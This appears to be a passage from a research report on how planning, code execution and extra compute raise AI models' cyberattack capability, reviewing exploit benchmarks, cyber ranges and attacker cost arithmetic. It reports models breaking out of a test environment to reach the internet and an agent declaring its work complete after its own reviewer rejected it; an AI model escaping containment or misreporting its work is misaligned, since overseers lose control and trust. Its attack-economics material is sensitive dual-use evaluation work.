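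|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 14 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 69 | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 0.2 | 82% |

A group that has an expert saves labour as it moves down the table to more reliable models. An expert who could support one attack with the least reliable model can support fifty with the most reliable. For someone who has no expert, the chance of success rises from almost zero to very good. The objection therefore holds for a well-staffed intelligence service attacking a single important target, but not for an amateur.

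Saving labour can also increase the number of attacks. Few people can run a 20-hour attack, and attacking one organisation leaves them less time to attack others. GTG-1002 largely escaped this limit because the model did most of the hands-on work. If a supervised attack takes an hour of expert time instead of 20, the same people can attempt 20 times as many.

Cheaper attacks also make smaller targets worth attacking. Suppose an expert's time costs $100 an hour and an attack on a small clinic brings in $500 on average. If the attack took 20 hours of the expert's time, it would lose $1,500. If a model did the work with one hour of supervision, at the $85 that AISI paid for a long run with Opus 4.6, the same attack would make $315. The clinic would lose the protection of being unprofitable to attack, even though its defences were no worse than before.

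How far an amateur can do without an expert depends on judgment as well as persistence, and the evidence on judgment favours the objection. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are very different from hacking, but GTG-1002's people also kept the decisions that needed judgment for themselves. A spy looking for one particular secret needs a good deal of judgment, much more than a criminal who encrypts whatever files he can reach and demands a ransom.

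## How much running code adds

A model that plans well still has to find out whether each step worked. Running code gives it that feedback and lets it change things outside the conversation.

A model without tools only produces text, which has no effect until someone acts on it. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "action amplification" for what can happen once a model has tools. A small misreading that would have produced a wrong sentence can instead alter data or change someone's permissions. They mainly discuss accidents, but the same holds for misuse, because instructions for breaking into a network do no damage until a person or program carries them out.

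Running code can also have effects that reach further than anyone intended. According to simonw's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment in July 2026. The environment let them install software packages but otherwise kept them off the internet. The models ran code to exploit a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the packages, and eventually got online.

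### What feedback does

Suppose a school's program for averaging marks crashes on one class. A model that can only read the code may find several plausible causes, such as a missing mark, an unusual character in a pupil's name, or a class with no pupils, which would make the program divide by zero. It picks the most likely one and writes a fix. Someone at the school then has to install it, run the program and copy the result back to the model, and repeat all this if the guess was wrong.

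A model that can run the program sees the crash. The error message identifies a division by zero, which rules out the other causes. The model fixes the faulty line and runs the program's tests. These show that the program now prints a blank where another part needs a number, a second fault that the crash had hidden.

Feedback matters more when a task has several parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repair needs three correct choices, each from ten equally likely options. There are 1,000 combinations, so a single guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the model can test only complete repairs, it needs about 500 tries on average. If it can test each choice separately, it needs an average of 5.5 tries per choice, or 16 to 17 in all. At five minutes per test, a person could run those 16 or 17 tests for the model in about an hour and a half, while 500 would take about 42 hours.

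Running the program helps less when a wrong result looks right. If the program ignores absent pupils but the school wants to count them as zero, it runs without an error message, and the model has to know the school's rule to notice the mistake.

### From a suspected flaw to a working exploit

A model looking for security flaws faces the same problem as one reading the school's code. Code that looks dangerous may be safe, as the false alarms in AISLE's test showed. A crash shows that a flaw exists, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it does not show that anyone could use the flaw to cause harm. An exploit that works when run shows both that the flaw is real and that an attacker can use it. The step from flaw to exploit is therefore the clearest place to look for the value of feedback.

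*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome. Each agent received an input that set off a flaw and had two hours to turn it into an exploit. To succeed, the agent had to obtain a secret that it could reach only by running code without permission. With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15.

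Mythos Preview obtained the secret on another 69 tasks by using a different flaw from the one assigned. The researchers did not count these as successes, although they would be successes for an attacker.

When the successful tasks were repeated with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45, GPT-5.5 on 21 and GPT-5.4 on three. The other models failed every time.

One run by GPT-5.4 shows how feedback helps. The input it received crashed only a version of V8 built for debugging and produced a harmless error message on the ordinary version. The model varied the input until the ordinary version malfunctioned too. Its first attempt to read the secret failed, so it changed its approach and eventually succeeded, but it did not succeed after the researchers turned V8's defences back on.

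Models differ much more in writing exploits than in reproducing flaws. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws from a description, Anthropic measured a score of 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. On ExploitGym, which tests exploit writing, Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6.

Anthropic ran the ExploitGym trials of both models itself. Cheng and colleagues write that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. The extra file is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The scores are also from May 2026, and Mythos Preview's 157 successes (17%) are well below what OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Cyber in November.

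### Where models get stuck

A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how close a model came. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore divided exploit writing into stages and checked each one by running the model's code. It used 41 known flaws in V8 with its normal defences on, and showed each model the official fix. A model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Each turn consisted of some reasoning and one tool call.

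The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which selected models reached each stage at least once. The sandbox keeps a fault in V8 from spreading to the rest of the browser.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
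| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All these models had the same machine and tools, and they could submit code as often as they liked and learn which stages it had reached, much as in the example where the model tests each choice separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 made almost no progress despite this feedback. A model can learn from running code that something failed, but it still has to work out why.

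Some models also give up before the feedback can help. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had judged a flaw impossible to exploit. The models may sometimes have been right, since nobody knows whether every flaw in ExploitGym is exploitable. Trying to exploit a flaw can prove that it is dangerous but not that it is safe.

The success rates depend heavily on which flaws the testers choose. Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench, but only 9% of those in ExploitGym with defences on. For ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley chose flaws for which Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit, and allowed three attempts. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues used a much broader set and allowed one. Neither percentage estimates a model's chance of exploiting a flaw picked at random from real software.

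An attacker may also need an exploit that works the first time. Lee and Brumley counted a stage only if the code passed in three rounds with randomised conditions. Cheng and colleagues report that, for one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits depended on luck. Lee had once discussed the approach it used with another researcher and dismissed it as too complex.

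Cheng and colleagues also tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Attackers had exploited all 12 after the models' training data ended, and each model had eight attempts at each contract in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next best model. Feedback is unusually clear in this task because the simulation shows exactly how much an attempt would have stolen. The dollar total is a poor measure of skill, though, since a few contracts that hold a lot of money can account for most of it.

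Anthropic's Firefox trial tested whether models could also choose among flaws. The Mythos Preview system card describes 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Each model had five attempts per group, 250 in all, to produce a working exploit against the browser's code engine. The engine ran without the browser's outer sandbox and some of its other defences. If the 181 exploits that Carlini and colleagues counted come from these 250 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time. Across this trial and a variant of it, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

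In the variant, Anthropic removed the two most useful flaws, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before. After reading a few transcripts, the researchers guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised those two flaws but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more deeply once the two were gone. If so, it had feedback that its attempts were failing but was too slow to try something else.

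Models acquired these abilities quickly. The security company Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports results on tasks the company keeps private so that models can't learn the answers in training. The hardest tasks include combining several flaws and analysing an undocumented system. Leading models scored near zero on these until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data, scaffolds and tools, and its figures average different models in different set-ups. The figures therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the models, let alone from running code.

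Irregular also found that the models of that time were good at individual commands but weak at strategy. We should expect this if feedback mainly corrects single actions. An error message usually appears when a command fails, but not when it runs correctly without advancing the goal.

### The same model with better tools

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested whether better tools help the same model attack computer networks. They used 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with known flaws and no defenders. Claude Sonnet 4 had five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network to steal important data or take over an important machine. It succeeded at least once on three networks with a plain command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, and on 37 with Incalmo, a set of tools the researchers built. Successful attacks with Incalmo cost at most $15 each.

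Sonnet 4 could run commands in both set-ups, so the comparison measures the effect of tool quality, not the effect of having no tools. With Incalmo, the model chose among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network. Conventional software carried them out, and other software kept track of what the attack had found. With the plain command line, the model had to write every command itself and remember the results. In the cases the researchers analysed most closely, 47 to 90% of what the models did with the command line was irrelevant to the goal, and they often got the relevant commands wrong.

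The researchers then removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. When ten models had to choose from narrow commands instead of the five broad tasks, none succeeded on any of ten networks. Without access to the record-keeping software, the models succeeded on one to five fewer of the ten networks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all the tasks as well as choose them, it failed on all three networks tested.

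Good tools also compensated for a weak model. In a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo stole the contents of every database, while the larger Sonnet 4 with a command line stole one file. But tools alone were not enough. Caldera, an established attack simulator with over 1,000 actions and no language model, failed on all ten networks where the researchers tried it.

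This seems to support controlling tools instead of models. However, Incalmo contained much of the expertise the attacks required, including ready-made exploits. Anthropic cautioned that the researchers had built some of the tools with these test networks in mind, and that an attacker would have to add new ones to threaten real networks.

The study also used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models need less help. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard, freely available tools. Botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote an exploit for it without looking anything up or revising its code. Running code let the model act here but gave it little useful feedback, because it could already write the exploit unaided. AISI's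 *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found that each new model got further than the last on the same number of tokens.

ExploitBench gave nearly the opposite result from Incalmo. Lee and Brumley tried GPT-5.5 in three set-ups. When it received prompts during the attempt, such as a reminder to submit its work, it gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but still didn't produce a complete exploit. With OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex CLI, it produced one, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10. Mythos Preview produced 18 complete exploits in the plainest set-up. The prompts that helped GPT-5.5 made Gemini 3.1 Pro do worse, partly because more of its runs broke off early.

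The two studies' results probably differ because different parts of their tasks were hard. Incalmo's software could do the hard parts of attacks that used known flaws, so the model mainly had to choose what to do next. In ExploitBench the hard part was writing the exploit, which no tool could supply. Neither study tested a model on the same task without letting it execute anything, so neither measures how much execution itself adds.

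### Whether execution belongs to the model

A critic can object that running code is part of how a company deploys a model and shouldn't count as an ability of the model. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview "outputs text only". When an agent runs a program, the model writes a request and the scaffold carries it out on a machine. A cautious company could sell the model as an adviser, without giving it a machine to run code on.

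This works fairly well for a hosted product, such as a chat service that runs code on the company's own machines. The company can remove the tool, disconnect it from the internet or limit what it does. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting the model propose actions while separate software decides which to allow. A person would confirm medium-risk actions, and the riskiest would need an independent check.

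When a customer uses the model through a programming interface, the customer's software sends text to the model, runs any commands in the reply on the customer's own machine and returns the results. The company that provides the model sees the text but doesn't control the machine, so it can't prevent the commands from running by withholding a tool.

A model that can run code can still refuse a request. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it had used any tool in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The researchers used ordinary prompts, so this doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone trying to get past them. The filters judge what the user and the model write, so they are a safeguard on the model rather than a restriction on its tools.

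No one can stop people from giving tools to an open-weight model. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, inside Claude Code, which a rival company had built for its own models. It exploited only four flaws, evidently because of the model's own limits rather than any difficulty in attaching tools to it. Singer and colleagues have published Incalmo's code for anyone to use. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's investigators found that commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so they ran the newer GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to simonw. Attackers can also run open-weight models on their own machines.

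Withholding code execution from a hosted model does more to limit the number of attacks than to prevent a particular one, because the user can still run code by hand. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's successful attempts took an average of 55 minutes and 225 calls to the model, or about one call every 15 seconds. If a person copied each command and result by hand at one exchange a minute, a successful attempt would take nearly four hours. Someone who badly wanted one exploit would accept that delay. Working through all 898 flaws, at an average of 289 calls each, would take about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

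The machine is separate from the model, as the objection says, but the ability to use the machine well is part of the model. On identical machines, Mythos Preview wrote 18 complete exploits and Opus 4.7 wrote none. If a company sells a model without a machine, customers who can supply one can still use this ability. Testers should therefore let a model run code whenever customers will be able to reach it through an API or download its weights, even if the company's own product won't let it run code.

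## How much extra computing and extra copies add

Suppose a shop's accounts for the year are $400 short and the owner asks an AI agent to find out why. The owner can put more computing into the problem by letting one agent investigate for longer, starting again with a fresh agent, or having twelve copies each check one month.

A longer run helps if the agent is still making progress and remembers what it has ruled out. Repeated runs help if the attempts differ and someone can recognise the right answer. Recognising it is easy here because the explanation must account for exactly $400. Many copies help if the work can be split between them. Twelve copies could check the invoices month by month, but if each month's figures depend on corrections to the month before, most of the copies would have to wait.

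### Longer runs

Until late 2025, letting an agent run for longer often helped little, because it would lose track of its task or fail to recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes tests by AISI and Irregular, found that models released in November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

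AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent:

S = a + b log₁₀ T

Here S is the success rate, T is the number of tokens per attempt, and a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so each gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the formula continued to hold, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derived the same pattern mathematically by treating a model's reasoning as a search through a network of skills.

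The steady rise probably occurs because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared 289 tasks in security and software engineering. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents complete longer tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

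No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. At the 100-million-token limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. As of April 2026, Mythos Preview was still getting further as the token budget grew.

There were signs of a plateau by June. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at how much five models gained between 50 and 100 million tokens. Three were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stalled, apparently because it wasn't capable of getting further. A newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top of the scale, where it had few steps left to gain.

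McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on tasks outside security. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget. The budget increases differ in size, so the last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
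| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The converted figure for TerminalBench is uncertain because the token budget rose so little. It still suggests that the small gain there reflects the small budget increase more than a limit on performance. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

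Extra tokens barely improved performance on HealthBench. AISI thinks more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. If so, results from security tasks will overstate how much extra tokens help with harmful work that is slow or hard to check.

Agents also don't always use their full budget. *ExploitGym* found models abandoning flaws early, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that each spent less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the work.

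How much a model gains from extra computing may depend partly on how its developer trained it. Developers often cap the length of a model's answers during training, and *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that this can improve accuracy near the cap but reduce the gains from more computing later.

### Starting again

At some point, starting a new attempt becomes a better use of tokens than continuing an old one. Liu, Mang and colleagues (*When Agents Slow Down*, 2026) looked for that point by giving four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space. These problems have no final answer, so the researchers could score each agent's best solution throughout the run.

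Researchers compared each agent's progress with what repeated attempts would achieve. If attempts are independent and equally good on average, each is equally likely to be the best. The best of n attempts then beats the best of m others with odds of n to m, so the best of ten beats a single other attempt 10 times out of 11. At first, the agents often improved faster than repeated attempts would, because they learned from their earlier work, but by the largest budgets they were improving more slowly.

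For the open-weight model Kimi K2.7, the turning point on one packing problem came at 38 million tokens. With a total of 100 million tokens, three runs did better than one long run or ten short ones. By the researchers' ratings, the three runs would beat the single run about 82% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and then has trouble abandoning it, while a fresh run may choose a better one.

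The best human contestants on similar problems, by contrast, kept improving over contests of 10 to 14 days and eventually overtook the agents on a problem that both had attempted. METR (2026) likewise judged that on most tasks today, returns to extra spending level off sooner for agents than for people. A skilled team with weeks to spare may therefore gain more from extra time than an agent gains from extra tokens.

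The gain from repeated attempts also depends on being able to tell which ones succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. This raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they were not. On HealthBench, models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

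### What $220,000 bought in mathematics

A mathematical proof is unusually easy to check if a model writes it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean to test models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

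Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various scaffolds. The original test had produced two solutions for roughly $20,000. The further attempts brought the total to five of the 68 problems, for more than $220,000. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each. The successful attempts themselves cost less than $5,000 in total, so failed attempts accounted for about 98% of the spending.

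Repetition helped much more on some problems than on others. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four attempts at it. On the other problems that Epoch tried repeatedly, only 4 of 182 attempts succeeded. Each of those four cost more than $300, which suggests that longer runs mattered at least as much as repeated attempts.

An accident in the original test also shows how a score depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated its spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts meant to stop at $300 ran to about $550. One of them solved a third problem for $405, but Epoch excluded that solution from the score. The same run therefore scores two with a $300 limit and three with a $550 limit.

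Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the extra attempts were unsystematic and are not a benchmark score. They are good evidence that returns diminished steeply for this model, but not of the exact rate, and they are weak evidence that the remaining problems were out of reach. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. That count does not show how much of the progress came from better models and how much from more computing.

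### Dividing the work among copies

Running many copies at once mainly saves time. Ten copies working for an hour use about as many tokens as one copy working for ten hours. How much time they save depends on how much of the work has to be done in order. If that share is s, then N copies finish the job faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, if a quarter of the work has to be done in order, ten copies finish about three times as fast as one, and no number of copies can finish more than four times as fast.

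The share s is small for finding flaws in a large program and large for working through a single company's network. Attacks on separate companies hardly depend on one another, so an attacker who wants many victims can use copies much more efficiently than one who wants a particular victim. Copies can also cooperate on one job, as several hundred agents did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, according to METR.

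### Buying skill, and buying attempts

A person can make up for some of the skill an attack needs by paying for more computing. AISI estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, leading models complete 80% of security tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, and that with 50 million tokens they do as well on tasks that take 14 hours. The user can raise the limit without learning anything. In AISI's earlier tests at 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder Zero Energy range cost $168, as Help Net Security reported.

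But extra computing at run time helps a weak model much less. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, finds that models trained with more computing score higher at any budget. To make up for a tenfold reduction in training computing, a user would have to use about 25 times as much computing to run the model. MIRI also finds that gains eventually level off, whereas all ten models on AISI's shorter security tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The difference may arise because security tasks give an agent plenty of feedback. Even so, Sonnet 4.5's failure to get further on The Last Ones shows that extra tokens cannot always make up for a missing skill.

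A low success rate is also less reassuring when attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs c and a success is worth V to the attacker, attacking is profitable on average when the chance of success is above c/V. If a success is worth $5,000, an attacker who hires an expert at $2,000 per attempt profits only if more than 40% of attempts succeed, while one who runs an agent at $10 per attempt profits if more than 1 in 500 succeed.

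The same attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. Attacks on 1,000 small firms at $10 each would cost $10,000, and a 2% success rate would give the attacker access to about 20 of them. Each firm's risk would be low, but one person would have done as much damage as a well-staffed group. Deciding what to do with the 20 networks would still take someone time, unless the model could do that too.

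### What a test on a small budget can show

If a model's score is still rising when a test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and a finding that the model is not dangerous holds only up to the number of tokens tested. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens on The Last Ones would have recorded no completed attacks for any model, including the version of Mythos Preview that completed 6 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens.

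Small budgets can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released in the year before its study, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI has kept the smaller limit for some tests so it can compare new models with old ones. That is sensible for tracking a trend, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the larger budget.

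The number of attempts matters as well as their length. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A useful report of a failed test would therefore give the scaffold, the tokens per attempt and the number of attempts.

Even a successful test can understate what a model can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI regarded the Zero Energy results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. A larger budget, a better scaffold or human guidance might have improved the results.

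Nobody can test a model with an unlimited budget, so this reasoning, taken too far, would justify restricting any model. A practical answer is to test up to what a plausible attacker could spend and check whether the score has stopped rising. For single security skills, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in AISI's set would cost only about $3,550 at $10 a run. Testing is much harder for tasks that take a person weeks, or for misuse by a state, which could spend far more than any tester.

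AISI is trying to predict the results of runs that use a lot of computing from runs that use less. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. With either approach, evaluators still have to judge the attacker's budget, and a score that has stopped rising may rise again with a better scaffold.

### What limits an attacker's spending

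Diminishing returns limit anyone who needs one particular success. AISI and Irregular measured cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As runs get longer, this cost first falls, because very short runs rarely finish, and then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. Attackers, like testers, can look for the cheapest run length, but on a hard enough target even that may cost more than success is worth. Falling prices weaken this protection over time.

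A company that hosts a model can limit how many tokens each account uses. An attacker can spread the work over many accounts, though each new account gives the company another chance to catch them. These limits don't apply to an open-weight model run on a private machine.

Defenders who notice failed attempts can stop an attacker from trying again. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI counts a security team that detects and responds to attacks among the important remaining barriers, along with the model supplier's safeguards and monitoring. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had such a security team.

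This protection covers only the part of an attack that happens on the victim's network. Much of the search for an exploit can happen elsewhere, because anyone can install a copy of a widely used program on a private machine. An agent can fail thousands of times against that copy without alerting anyone, and the victim sees only the exploit that finally works.

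## Whether serious harm requires all three

Zero Energy, a cyber range, is the strongest test so far of planning, code execution and extra computing together. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

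The Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its three parts, for office work, network management and research, are administered separately. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. In The Last Ones, the designers planted a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

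Each agent started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details and no internet access, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 runs. Mathur reported that GPT-6 Astra did it in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated fault cut another short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did it. Twelve successes in 12 runs is a strong result, but the true success rate could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence.

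### What the models did on Zero Energy

The models had to do demanding long-horizon planning because nobody gave them intermediate goals. They had to choose their own and drop the ones that led nowhere. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned across systems.

The experiments depended on code execution, and the Astra models also built or repaired their own tools. They therefore did some of the work that researchers did in the Incalmo study, where Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on most networks only after researchers supplied good tools. AISI had not seen models do this "original and experimental security research" before.

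GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A limit of $168 per run would have cut off about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, and a limit of $50 nearly all of them. The results give some idea of what the models could have done with less computing, though an agent that knew its budget was small might have worked differently.

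AISI gives many reasons besides the disabled safeguards not to treat the result as a prediction about real companies. The range ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to alarms, so an agent lost only time and tokens when an attempt failed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

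The systems' security updates dated from before September 2026, and AISI had switched off a Windows protection for stored login details because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small, with a narrow target and no cloud services, real users or old systems. Some of these simplifications probably made the attack harder, since old systems and careless users often give attackers a way in. Haigh noted that the range may be more secure than many real company networks.

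The configuration error matters more because it let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The runs show what the models can do once inside a network, but not whether they could have got in. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

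Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious. The company found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, since AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened. The configuration error may explain some of the difference, or the two organisations may define "hardened" differently.

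Irregular's results also show that scores on single skills explain little about how a model performs on a full attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94% on individual network-attack tasks, 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% on avoiding detection. Yet GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. By the step formula, small differences can produce a gap this large over a long attack. But Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked some knowledge that every successful route required.

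### The missing experiment

AISI let every model plan, run code and use many tokens. Its results show the three abilities working together, but they cannot show that an attack needs each of them. Testing that would require removing one ability at a time.

A full experiment would run one model on one range in eight conditions, one for each combination of the three abilities being present or absent. The table outlines how testers could do this.

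| Ability | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | One agent keeps its record for the whole run | A fresh copy takes over every ten actions and doesn't know what earlier copies tried |
| Code execution | The agent sees the result of every command | The agent writes a whole attack in advance, and software runs it and reports only success or failure |
| Extra computing | 100 million tokens | 5 million tokens |

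Call the success rate with all three abilities P₁₁₁, the rate without planning P₀₁₁, and so on, with the digits standing for planning, execution and computing in that order. Planning is necessary on this range if P₀₁₁ is close to zero, and the same test works for the other two. The three abilities do more than the sum of the parts if

P₁₁₁ − P₀₀₀ > (P₁₀₀ − P₀₀₀) + (P₀₁₀ − P₀₀₀) + (P₀₀₁ − P₀₀₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model succeeds 0% of the time with none of the abilities, 5% with any one of them and 90% with all three. The separate gains add up to 15 points, so the other 75 come from combining the abilities. If any two of them gave a success rate of 30%, no single ability would be strictly necessary, even though the three added far more together than separately. People who argue about the combination often confuse the claim that all three abilities are necessary with the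 claim that they add more together than separately.

The experiment would be cheap. Twelve runs in each of the eight conditions would cost about $16,000 in total at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, and less in practice because half of the 96 runs would stop at the smaller budget. If the model failed all 12 runs in a condition, we could be 95% confident that its true success rate there was at most 22%.

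A test in which a fresh copy of the model takes over halfway would be harder to interpret, because the copy loses useful facts as well as the plan. The testers would also need to run a version in which the copy inherits only the facts. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeds so reliably on the Zero Energy range that losing a mildly helpful ability might not visibly change its results. A harder range would solve that problem, but the findings would still apply only to networks like the one tested.

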